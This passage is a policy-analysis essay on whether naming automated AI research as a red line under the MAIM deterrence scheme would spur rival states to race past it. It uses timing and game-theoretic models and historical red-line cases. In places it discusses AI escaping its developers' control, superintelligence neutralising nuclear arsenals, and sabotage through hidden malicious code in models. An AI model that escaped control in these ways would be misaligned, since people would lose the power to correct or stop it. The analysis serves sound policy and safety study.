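# Whether naming an AI red line turns it into a finish line for rival states

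## The proposed red line and the objection to naming it

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it look likely to fail or to bring the actor more harm than benefit. States have based much of their security policy on it since 1945, chiefly around nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued in March 2025 that great powers could also deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such attempts. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks soon gave an example of what might trigger sabotage: handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. But a government that learns which step its rivals fear most also learns which step may be most valuable, and might try to complete it before anyone can react. A clearly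 marked limit might also give wary governments an obvious place to stop.

### Deterrence and red lines

*Red line* is an old term for a declared limit whose crossing should trigger a response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, explains what a red line needs to work in *Refining MAIM* (2025), its critique of the proposal. The state that draws the line must be able to see a crossing. Its rival must believe that the state has both the means and the will to respond, and must expect to lose more from the response than it would gain by crossing. The line must also be placed so that the rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing it.

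A red line need not be explicit. The United States is deliberately vague about its intentions over Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity, but the implied trigger is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island, which anyone would recognise.

*Deterrence by denial* is a threat to make an act fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. *Deterrence by punishment* is a threat to harm the actor even if the act succeeds, and economic sanctions are a common example. Theorists often regard denial as more stable and less likely to lead to escalation, provided that it can stop the act. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a large AI project down, and a few months' delay is a weak deterrent when success would bring dominance over everyone else.

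### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). It concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains the premise that a state with sole access to superintelligence might invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralise other countries' nuclear arsenals. Promises of peaceful use would not help, since American assurances, for example, would not reassure Russia. If the developer lost control of the system, its allies would be in danger too. On this reasoning, a rival would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed.

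The threatened response escalates from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with the milder steps gives its target a chance to back down. Most of the steps are forms of denial, because they aim to stop the project itself, but the last crosses into punishment.

MAIM resembles MAD less closely than its name suggests. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM does not centre on retaliatory strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, and compare it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Under MAIM, rivals act because a project looks dangerous, before it has harmed them. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on verifiable limits.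 They add that it could be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence, if the threat steered that state towards a less dangerous method.

Some critics reject the scheme before considering where its line should go. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, naming the line matters much less, because the threat to enforce it would be weak. The dispute over naming matters only if sabotage would work at least some of the time.

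### How recursion became the named line

Hendrycks and Khoja define *intelligence recursion*, or recursion for short, as fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from today's research that AI merely assists. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, his commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, that much of the field calls this idea recursive self-improvement, in which smarter AI builds smarter AI, perhaps very fast. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace and exists in 10,000 copies, nominally equal to the labour of a million people. Research also needs chips and time for experiments, so progress is unlikely to speed up in proportion, but even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

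The same arithmetic shows why recursion might alarm a country that is only slightly behind. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States and question whether either could open a decisive gap. If the leader starts a recursion and works ten times faster while the follower continues at the ordinary pace, the leader will have made five years' worth of ordinary progress by the time the follower reaches the leader's starting point six months later. A reply beneath their article gives this as the reason attempting a recursion counts as a "bid for dominance" when other AI development might not.

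The March paper had not settled on recursion as the trigger. It called for clear escalation ladders and warned against "destabilizing AI projects" without saying exactly which projects qualified. Its appendix listed fully autonomous AI research among several critical capabilities, alongside sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that accompanied the paper in TIME, described the trigger as a rival on the "cusp of recursively-improving superintelligence", a point that is hard to identify from abroad. The op-ed also urged Washington to make clear that any destabilising project would provoke retaliation, a much wider warning.

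Critics objected to the lack of a clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney put one first in their list of seven features that make mutual assured destruction work. They argued that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas gradual progress towards superintelligence has no equivalent moment. In a post on X that MIRI quoted on 11 April 2025, Hendrycks wrote that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would be "an example red line". He added that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

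By 22 September, Hendrycks and Khoja were presenting recursion as a line that the original paper had already specified. They wrote that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves. They denied that deterrence needs precise lines fixed in advance, and said that ambiguity and continuing dialogue can also shape a rival's sense of risk. But they accepted that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not guide anyone. If recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, they added, inspection and verification could support an earlier line.

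These exchanges produced a named red line without an exact threshold. MIRI expects AI's help to AI researchers to grow smoothly, which invites *salami slicing*, progress in steps too small for any one of them to seem to justify a response. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson addresses the same difficulty, asking how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. In addition, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not speak for any government. They have proposed a line for states to declare, and rivals would take a state's declaration far more seriously than a post on X.

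### The finish-line objection

The objection to such a declaration is that it rewards a state for crossing the line before its rivals can respond. The strongest version of this objection has five premises and does not assume that governments are reckless or foolish. The third premise compares two durations. *Completion time* is the time from crossing the line to gaining an advantage that sabotage can no longer undo. *Response time* is the time from the crossing to effective disruption, including detection, decision and action.

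1. A state that completes a recursion and keeps control of the result gains an advantage that rivals cannot reverse, and governments believe this.
2. Sabotage works only until that point. Afterwards the winner can block it or shrug it off.
3. Completion time may be shorter than response time, and a state can improve its odds by preparing before it crosses.
4. A line shelters whatever lies in front of it. Governments that have promised to attack a recursion will find it harder to justify attacking the data centres and nearly autonomous research tools that make a fast one possible.
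5. Declaring the line tells every rival that the declarer considers this step decisive, and roughly where the danger of sabotage begins.

The red line meant to trigger sabotage would then become a target to race for. A calculating state would gather what it needs on the permitted side and cross in a single rush. If it finished in time, its rivals would face a *fait accompli*, a gain made so quickly that they must either accept it or escalate to reverse it.

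Two published criticisms resemble this argument but don't make it. Mazarr observes that a side which reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could prevent the other from attacking at all, and so would hold a veto over the other's MAIM strategy. MIRI objects that reacting to the deployment of systems capable of recursion is "as late in the game as one could possibly react", with very little distance between acceptable use and decisive advantage. Both criticisms are about timing and would hold even if nobody had named a line. Only the premises about shelter and information make *declaring* the line part of the problem. Mazarr would have the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while MIRI would keep deterrence but draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can watch, such as advanced chip fabrication or large concentrations of computing power.

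A formal model shows how much hangs on the threat's expiry date. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a state is indifferent between striking first and waiting when the prize is worth

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the destructive cost of nuclear war and I is the up-front cost of acting. Put D at 100 and I at 1, purely for illustration. A strike with an even chance of success then needs a prize worth 102, and a strike with a 5% chance needs one worth 1,920. Secure retaliatory forces push π towards zero, so the required prize becomes enormous and waiting is safe. In the model's AGI race waiting offers no such safety. The winner dominates the loser in every domain, which removes any credible second strike, and if the winner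 fails to align its system the loser suffers the ruin as well.

MAIM's defenders can fairly reply that their strategy has always relied on stopping the project early rather than on retaliation. Whether a rival can respond before the project is finished therefore matters more to them than it did to the Cold War planners. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise expects such a pace to leave China time to respond, but allows that an unexpected jump in capabilities could catch China unawares.

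The premise about shelter looks weaker to me than the rest of the chain if states follow the whole proposal.

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to increase pressure as their discomfort grows, and they would treat heavy hardening against sabotage as evidence of hostile intent. A rival's preparations would therefore carry some risk well before it reached the line. Those preparations would be much safer if a government announced the line but applied no pressure before it.

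The opposing view borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that parties often coordinate on a *focal point*, an outcome they choose because it stands out to all of them. "No fully automated AI research" may stand out in this way because it marks a difference in kind, whereas states could haggle over any limit on the degree of automation. A government that fears the race could then stop at that line, expecting its rival to do the same, and a public declaration would let each know that the other sees the same line.

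### What a declaration could change

People who hold these two views can be arguing about different effects. A declaration might change what a rival wants, what it expects, or what it prepares, and one change could make the rival more likely to cross the line while another makes it less likely.

A rival would want recursion more only if it learned something new about recursion's value from the declaration. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, it would learn little, since most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion and Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones. Mazarr reads the evidence on Chinese official thinking differently. He says most reports describe experts who see a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, and who see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Those experts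 could learn something new from an American threat to sabotage recursion.

This is awkward for MAIM, which depends on common knowledge. According to Mowshowitz, each major player must take superintelligence seriously, believe that another does, and expect that other to intervene. But the belief that makes the threat of intervention credible also gives states a reason to pursue superintelligence themselves. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace an all-out race to the expectation that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If every government already expects this, declaring a red line can add little temptation to race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes that extreme case, in which states race despite a high risk of catastrophe because guaranteed defeat looks worse.

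A rival that believes the threat behind a red line will expect worse consequences for crossing it, and perhaps milder ones for stopping short. A rival that doubts the threat learns only that the declaring state considers the step decisive. Wildeford and Delaney give reasons for doubt. Training an AI model is still considered normal conduct, unlike launching missiles at a data centre. The United States also said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, which a would-be saboteur has to consider. Each government must also guess what the other will do at the line, and it has less reason to hurry if it expects its rival to stop there than if it expects its rival to rush across.

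A government with no plan to start a recursion might still begin assembling the chips, software and protected sites for one, in case a rival starts first. Some of these measures would shorten its own completion time, and others would lengthen its rivals' response time. Hendrycks and Khoja see a benefit in hardening because it diverts resources from research and, if the state also refuses transparency and talks, confirms that its intentions are belligerent. The diversion is plausible, but it is less plausible that hardening would confirm belligerence. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure as a purely defensive policy, and outsiders may be unable to tell which purpose the buildings serve. If two governments both took these precautions, each would have less time to react if the other started a recursion, even though neither wished to go first.

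## When crossing the line quickly pays

Whether such precautions make a crossing worthwhile depends on how long it takes to complete compared with how long a response takes. The small model below, created for this report, illustrates this comparison with arbitrary numbers, so only the direction of its results matters.

### A model of the decision to cross

Suppose a state can start a recursion now or wait. If it crosses the line, it has a probability p of finishing before its rivals can respond, and it then gains a prize worth V. Otherwise sabotage stops the project and the state bears a cost C, which covers the lost investment and any further punishment. Waiting is worth S. A state that cares only about expected value will cross when

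pV − (1 − p)C > S

Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + C) > S + C, so the state crosses whenever p exceeds the threshold

p* = (S + C) / (V + C)

If V is 100, C is 60 and S is 20, the threshold is 80/160, or 0.5, so the state crosses if it has a better than even chance of finishing first.

That chance depends on the two durations. Let response time be a fixed r months. Let completion time be random, with an exponential distribution and a mean of m months, so that a project still running is as likely to finish in one month as in any other. The probability of finishing within r months is

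p = 1 − e^(−r/m)

If a recursion takes six months on average and rivals need six months to stop one, p is 0.63 and the state crosses.

If a government declares the line, its agencies can settle in advance who watches for a crossing, who decides and what they would attack. If this halves the response time to three months, p falls to 0.39 and naming the line has made the threat work, as MAIM's supporters hope.

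But the rival hears the same declaration. It can gather chips and test its software while staying on the permitted side of the line, so that a recursion would take only two months on average once it began. If the response takes three months, the chance p that the rival finishes first rises to 0.78, and it crosses. Raising the penalty is a poor substitute for responding faster here, because C would have to rise from 60 to about 259 to deter the rival again.

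The rival could also slow the response by hardening its sites. If that pushes the response time back up to six months, p returns to 0.63 even though the recursion is no faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that once AI projects can withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM depends on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

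A rival might cross without preparing. If the declaration leads it to value the prize at 150 instead of 100, the threshold drops to 0.38, just under the 0.39 chance it already had. This matters most for an undecided state. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urge the United States not to provoke a race.

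Fear that the rival will cross lowers S, the value of waiting. The figure of 20 assumes that a state can expect its rival to wait too. If it fears that the rival will cross, waiting might be worth −20. The threshold then falls to 0.25, so a 0.39 chance of success is enough to justify crossing. Even a fairly mild suspicion can justify it. If waiting is worth 20 when the rival holds back and −60 when the rival crosses, the state should cross once it thinks the chance of the rival crossing is above roughly 21%.

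In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of situation a *trust dilemma*. Each state prefers that both hold back, and races only if it believes the other will. They contrast this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, but both are stable because neither state gains by changing course alone. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

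In this model, naming a red line turns it into a finish line only if it leads the rival to prepare, raises the rival's estimate of the prize, or makes the rival fear that the other side will cross. These effects must also outweigh whatever the declaring state gains in speed.

### Why crossing is not the same as winning

The phrase "finish line" suggests that the race ends when a state crosses it. In the model, that would mean a completion time close to zero. The probability of success would then be almost 1, and no penalty could deter the state because it would almost never incur one.

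Starting a recursion fits that picture poorly. A state that seizes an island in a fait accompli holds it the same day, but starting a recursion gives a state only a research programme, running in data centres that its rivals may still be able to reach. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents, and starting a recursion does neither.

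The second condition may be especially hard to meet. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney notes that a nuclear power can isolate its command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to physically disable its missiles would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads ready to launch. Mazarr expects many of advanced AI's advantages to take years to become tangible, since scientists must validate discoveries and factories must produce goods. If they are right, a state could complete a recursion and still be far from dominance.

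The threat of sabotage expires once the winning state can make sabotage ineffective, which could happen much sooner than dominance over its rivals. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as cybersecurity long before it does so generally. A state with such a system might shut out foreign hackers while it was still far from having any new superweapon. The same system would do little to stop a missile aimed at a data centre. The time a state needs to become safe from sabotage may therefore be short for cyberattack and much longer for physical attack. This is a problem for a scheme that prefers to begin with milder forms of sabotage, such as cyberattack.

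### How fast a recursion would run

Estimates of how long a recursion would take range from days to years. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, but say that David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, believes it could take only days to weeks. In the critique itself, Abecassis gives no figure and reports only that some people find it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond.

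The model can use either estimate as m, the mean completion time. The slowest response that still deters is m × ln((V + C)/(V − S)). This is 0.69m with the original numbers and 0.29m once fear has lowered the value of waiting to −20.

| Mean completion time | Slowest response that deters if waiting is worth 20 | Slowest response that deters if waiting is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10 days | 4 days |
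| 2 months | 6 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 1.7 months |
| 18 months | 12.5 months | 5.2 months |

A recursion lasting two weeks would give governments only days to detect it, agree on an attack and carry it out. One lasting 18 months would leave time for warnings and negotiation, even between frightened rivals. How long the recursion lasts matters far more than any extra preparation a declaration is likely to prompt on either side.

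Chan and colleagues offer some evidence on how fast AI would progress once it does all the research. That depends on whether the growing supply of AI researchers would outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which is usually measured by the *returns to research effort*. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

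The early months on that path are the slowest, so a rival that acts promptly has the most time. But the estimates are based on limited data and simplified models, and other constraints could slow a recursion further. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run for a leading model can take three months or more.

A minimum training time would make a quick response more effective than the exponential model implies. With a mean of six months, that model gives a recursion a 15% chance of finishing in its first month, which seems too high if each new generation of AI needs a long training run. Suppose instead that no recursion can finish in its first three months, and that the remaining time averages another three. The mean is still six months, and a rival that takes six months to respond still has a 63% chance of being too late. But a rival that responds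 within three months always succeeds.

Developers might avoid this minimum, though. Chan and colleagues note that developers could keep improving an existing model after its main training. A state could also complete a long training run without crossing the line, then start the recursion with the finished model.

Delaney observes that the leader may never gain a decisive advantage if AI improves too slowly. In the model, a slow recursion lowers both the prize and the chance of reaching it. The finish-line objection is therefore strongest when a recursion is fast enough to beat sabotage and opens a lead that rivals cannot close.

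### Missed crossings and false alarms

The time rivals have to respond starts running when a state crosses the line, even if no one notices. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could hide their work by spreading it across many sites or putting data centres underground. They add that a foreign government may struggle to judge what the AI can do even when a project is in plain view. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that much research could be automated without outsiders seeing it, because companies first use the relevant systems internally.

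MAIM's defenders think secrecy would be difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They also describe security at most labs as remarkably lax, which helps foreign spies. Katzke and Futerman expect energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity to reveal a superintelligence project.

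Most of these signs would reveal that a large project exists, but they would reveal much less about whether humans or AI systems were directing its research, which is what this red line depends on. A government could probably learn that from a well-placed spy or a stolen internal document, but it would be relying on a few sources for a decision that might start a war.

Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote the critique of MAIM's observability in AI Frontiers, describes two ways the decision could go wrong. In a *false positive*, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. In a *false negative*, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as a warning. Its R1 model, released in January 2025,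 needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials from two US administrations said they were surprised. The case shows that a government could count chips and data centres carefully and still misjudge a rival's progress, although R1 was not a recursion and DeepSeek did not try to hide the finished model.

Missed crossings and false alarms both weaken deterrence. In the case with a three-month response and a six-month recursion, a one-in-five chance that the deterring state never notices the crossing raises the rival's chance of success from 0.39 to 0.51, so the rival crosses. False alarms make waiting less valuable. If a state that stays behind the line still has a one-in-four chance of being attacked, at the same cost of 60, waiting is worth nothing on average. The threshold for crossing then falls to 0.375, below the original 0.39 chance of success,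 so the state again does better to cross.

Governments cannot easily reduce both errors at once. They can respond faster by acting on weaker evidence, but this produces more false alarms and gives the rival less reason to stay behind the line. The three-month response in the example would deter only if it came from better intelligence or better-prepared forces. If it came from a lower standard of proof, some or all of the benefit would be lost.

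Arnold fears that such uncertainty could produce a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for communication and verification would reduce the danger. The first half of that reply is sound but incomplete, because a declared line also gives governments a particular event to watch for, which they could misidentify.

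### Sabotage that only delays

In the model so far, timely sabotage ends the attempt for good. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this, because a state could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. MIRI adds that developers can go back to an earlier saved version if a training run is corrupted. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without halting them.

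A state has more reason to cross the line if it could recover from sabotage. Suppose a sabotaged state still has a 30% chance of rebuilding and winning the prize. Its threshold for crossing falls from 0.5 to 0.385, so the 0.39 chance that was previously too low is now just enough to justify crossing.

Delay could still help the saboteur. If China is about six months behind, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated, an attack that delays the United States by six months could erase the American lead, provided that China keeps working. The effects of some attacks might last longer. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney suggests that hidden malicious code, or just the claim to have planted some, could stop a government from trusting its own models with military work. However, Delaney personally estimates only about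 a 25% chance that the dynamics of MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months.

Leaders' attitudes to risk also matter. The state in the model will take any gamble with a high enough average payoff, but real governments often avoid such large risks. MIRI thinks a cautious leadership might hold back if it saw a high chance of losing a huge investment or starting a conflict, even when the expected value favoured crossing the line. The same leadership might take the gamble if it believed it would otherwise certainly lose.

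### Shared disaster and the Suicide Region

A state that crosses the red line also risks losing control of what it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that this risk is greatest when AI improves fast enough to give one state a decisive advantage. Methods for controlling today's systems may fail on far more capable ones, and developers would have very little time to find replacements. Moving fast helps a state escape sabotage, but it could also make the state more likely to lose control of its AI.

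In the timing model, suppose a completed recursion has a 15% chance of escaping control, with a loss of 200 to the state that started it. The average value of success falls from 100 to 55 and the threshold rises to 0.70, so even the original 0.63 chance of finishing first would no longer justify crossing. This assumes that a state can avoid the disaster by waiting. If its rival will cross regardless, a state that waits may suffer the same disaster without a chance at the prize.

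Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, builds a model around this problem. The paper has since taken the title *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and is the source of the nuclear comparison in the previous section. Two identical states compete to deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader, and pays an up-front cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower receives a share s. With probability 1 − π it causes a global disaster that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

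Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

A state will want to deploy first when the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the prize at which a state is willing to move first is

V_P = I / ((1 − 2s)π)

The size of the disaster does not appear. It does appear in V_S, the prize that would make deployment worthwhile in its own right:

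V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − s)π)

Tan calls the range of prizes between these two values the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With the earlier figures of 100 for D and 1 for I, an even chance of safety, and nothing for the follower, the region runs from 2 to 102. At a prize of 50, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead, although both would do better if neither deployed. Making the disaster ten times worse raises the upper end of the region to 1,002 but leaves the lower end at 2.

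This result depends on the assumption that one state's restraint does nothing to prevent the disaster. Tan accepts that more time for safety research can make AGI safer, so a delay by both states would help. But a state that waits alone gains no safety, because its rival deploys anyway.

Suppose instead that waiting raised the chance of avoiding disaster from 0.5 to 0.9, either because the rival also waited or because sabotage stopped the rival. The prize needed to justify moving first would rise from 2 to 82. With the larger disaster it would rise to 802, so a larger disaster does deter a state from moving first when waiting offers some protection. If waiting guaranteed safety, the prize needed with the original disaster would be 102, the same as in the nuclear standoff.

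Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result by letting each state's choice affect the danger. In their model, a state either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If losing control would do enough harm, both states pause out of self-interest. If the harm would be smaller, both may prefer a pause but fail to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the weaker state tries to overtake it. If it would be smaller still, both race, most likely when they are nearly level. States are also more inclined to race when they are more certain that superintelligence is achievable. This is a reason to word a declaration carefully, because a government that announces a red line to warn of superintelligence might also persuade a doubtful rival that it is within reach.

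A penalty that falls only on the leader makes leading less attractive, unlike a shared disaster, which cancels out because the follower suffers it too. Tan considers making developers post money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. A credible threat of sabotage should work in much the same way, although Tan does not make that comparison. The effect could be lost if a state thought itself the safer developer. With the same figures, a state that gave its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40% would want to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

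Tan also finds that monitoring can have opposite effects at different stages of a race. Early on, proof that a rival is far from deployment lets the leader slow down and work on safety. Near the end, proof that the rival is close may lead the weaker state to deploy an unsafe system. But Tan's model ends as soon as one state deploys, so the weaker state never has the option of sabotage. A state that detected a rival's recursion months before it finished would have that option. If responding took three months and a recursion took six months on average, the state would have about a 61% chance of stopping its rival in time. The more it trusted those odds, the less reason it would have to start its own recursion.

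## How states have responded to declared limits

Governments facing real red lines have often found an option between crossing the line and waiting, the only two choices in the timing model.

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) develops a theory of crises in which one side tries to take what it wants without permission and the other sets red lines to stop it. The usual account treats a crisis as a contest of resolve, in which each side makes threats and the more convincing one wins concessions. In Altman's theory, the side trying to take something doesn't have to convince anyone that it would fight a war, but it does have to find something valuable that it can take without openly attacking its opponent.

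Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates the fait accompli with an armed robber and a man holding a wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), threaten to shoot until the man hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man won't attack to get it back (a fait accompli). Altman gives Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as an example of a fait accompli. The bet makes sense only when the gain is limited, because a victim who stands to lose everything has little reason to give way.

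### Four weaknesses in a red line

Altman finds that faits accomplis are most likely where a red line has one of four weaknesses.

Exceeding an arbitrary limit slightly hardly looks like a violation, because the limit doesn't match any natural boundary. In 1984 Ronald Reagan warned Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5%. Pakistan soon exceeded that limit, but American aid continued until 1990.

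An imprecise red line leaves it unclear what would cross it. In August 2012, Barack Obama warned Syria against "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", without specifying how many weapons would be too many.

An *incomplete* line blocks one route to a goal and leaves another open. In 1948 the Western garrisons in Berlin made a Soviet assault on their sectors very dangerous, but the Soviet Union could still close the roads, railways and canals without firing on anyone. This blockade left the air route open, so the Western powers flew supplies in, and the Soviet Union could have stopped the aircraft only by attacking them.

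A line is *unverifiable* if a state can cross it without its opponent getting proof in time. The soldiers who took over Crimea, for example, wore no insignia, and Russia at first denied that they were Russian.

Altman tested the theory against every territorial fait accompli, or "land grab", since 1918. States gained territory this way far more often than by threatening a neighbour into giving it up. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a gray area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. That share is strong evidence of a preference for gray areas only if they make up a much smaller share of the places a state could have seized.

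The later briefing extends the period to 2017 and draws on Altman's article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*. It counts attempts to conquer a whole state as brute force, and attempts to take a small part of one as faits accomplis. Of 36 island seizures since 1918, only Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982 led to war, and no third party fired a shot to defend the victim.

Islands are the easiest case, since many have few inhabitants and losing one rarely threatens the owner's survival. The lack of outside help also matters less for MAIM, where a state that sabotaged a rival's recursion would be defending itself. But small seizures have continued since 1945 even as large conquests have become less common, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the book *Taking Territory*. The book draws on Altman's dataset of 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024.

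### Which nuclear limits are easiest to exploit

Nuclear programmes resemble AI research more closely than islands do. These programmes advance in stages, most of which have civilian uses, and a foreign government has to choose one stage as its limit.

"No nuclear weapons" is the most obvious red line and one of the easiest to exploit. A state can do almost everything else before it designs and assembles a bomb, and outsiders may miss that last step because it takes little space. Robinson, Diehl and Pack point out in *Crossing the Red Line* that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits only the production of the weapons themselves. A state can therefore claim a legal right to go up to the threshold, and it can explain nearly every earlier step as civilian. Even the final step is open to argument. Israel promised the United States that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear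 weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested to American officials that a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or announced it.

A ban on nuclear tests has the opposite strengths. Seismometers can detect most underground explosions, and there is little doubt about whether one has happened. But a state can build a usable arsenal without testing it, as South Africa did in the 1980s.

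Limits on the purity or quantity of enriched uranium come earlier in the process, and inspectors can measure both. But the limits are arbitrary, as the American warning to Pakistan showed, because 6% enrichment is little different from 5%. A ban on enrichment or on reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, avoids this problem by setting the limit at zero. Reprocessing needs a reactor and a large plant, both hard to hide. A centrifuge plant for enriching uranium can be much smaller, so a state might build one in secret.

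Robinson and colleagues note that some states that cross an early limit won't be seeking weapons. An early limit therefore leads to more false accusations, while a late one leaves less time to respond. The United States accepted the risk of false accusations with Taiwan, issuing three ultimatums in the late 1970s over enrichment and reprocessing. Taiwan gave way each time but secretly continued some of the work until the United States forced it to close the programme in 1988.

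### Iran, Syria and Korea

A state can respond to another state's declared limit in four ways. It can stop short of it. It can *probe*, by crossing in a small or deniable way to see what happens. It can *go round*, by pursuing the same goal in a way the limit doesn't cover. Or it can *sprint*, as the finish-line objection predicts, by crossing quickly and on a large scale to finish before anyone responds.

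In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, drew a red line on a cartoon bomb at the United Nations. The line stood for enough uranium enriched to around 20% purity to make one bomb after further enrichment, which analysts usually put at about 250 kilograms. Iran at first stayed below that limit by turning some of its 20% uranium into oxide for reactor fuel over the next year. It also got around the limit by installing more centrifuges, some of them faster models, so that it could enrich the rest of the way more quickly if it decided to.

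Obama's limit differed from Netanyahu's, and research summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative traces the disagreement to an assumption about testing. Netanyahu's limit implied that having enough material was as good as having a bomb, since a state has no technical need to test one. Obama's implied that Iran would carry out a test once it was ready to build an arsenal. The researchers preferred Obama's limit because they thought Iran was very unlikely to follow Israel in building an untested arsenal. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), however, argued that by singling out enrichment above 90% as the decisive sign, Washington gave the impression that it would tolerate work on warhead design.

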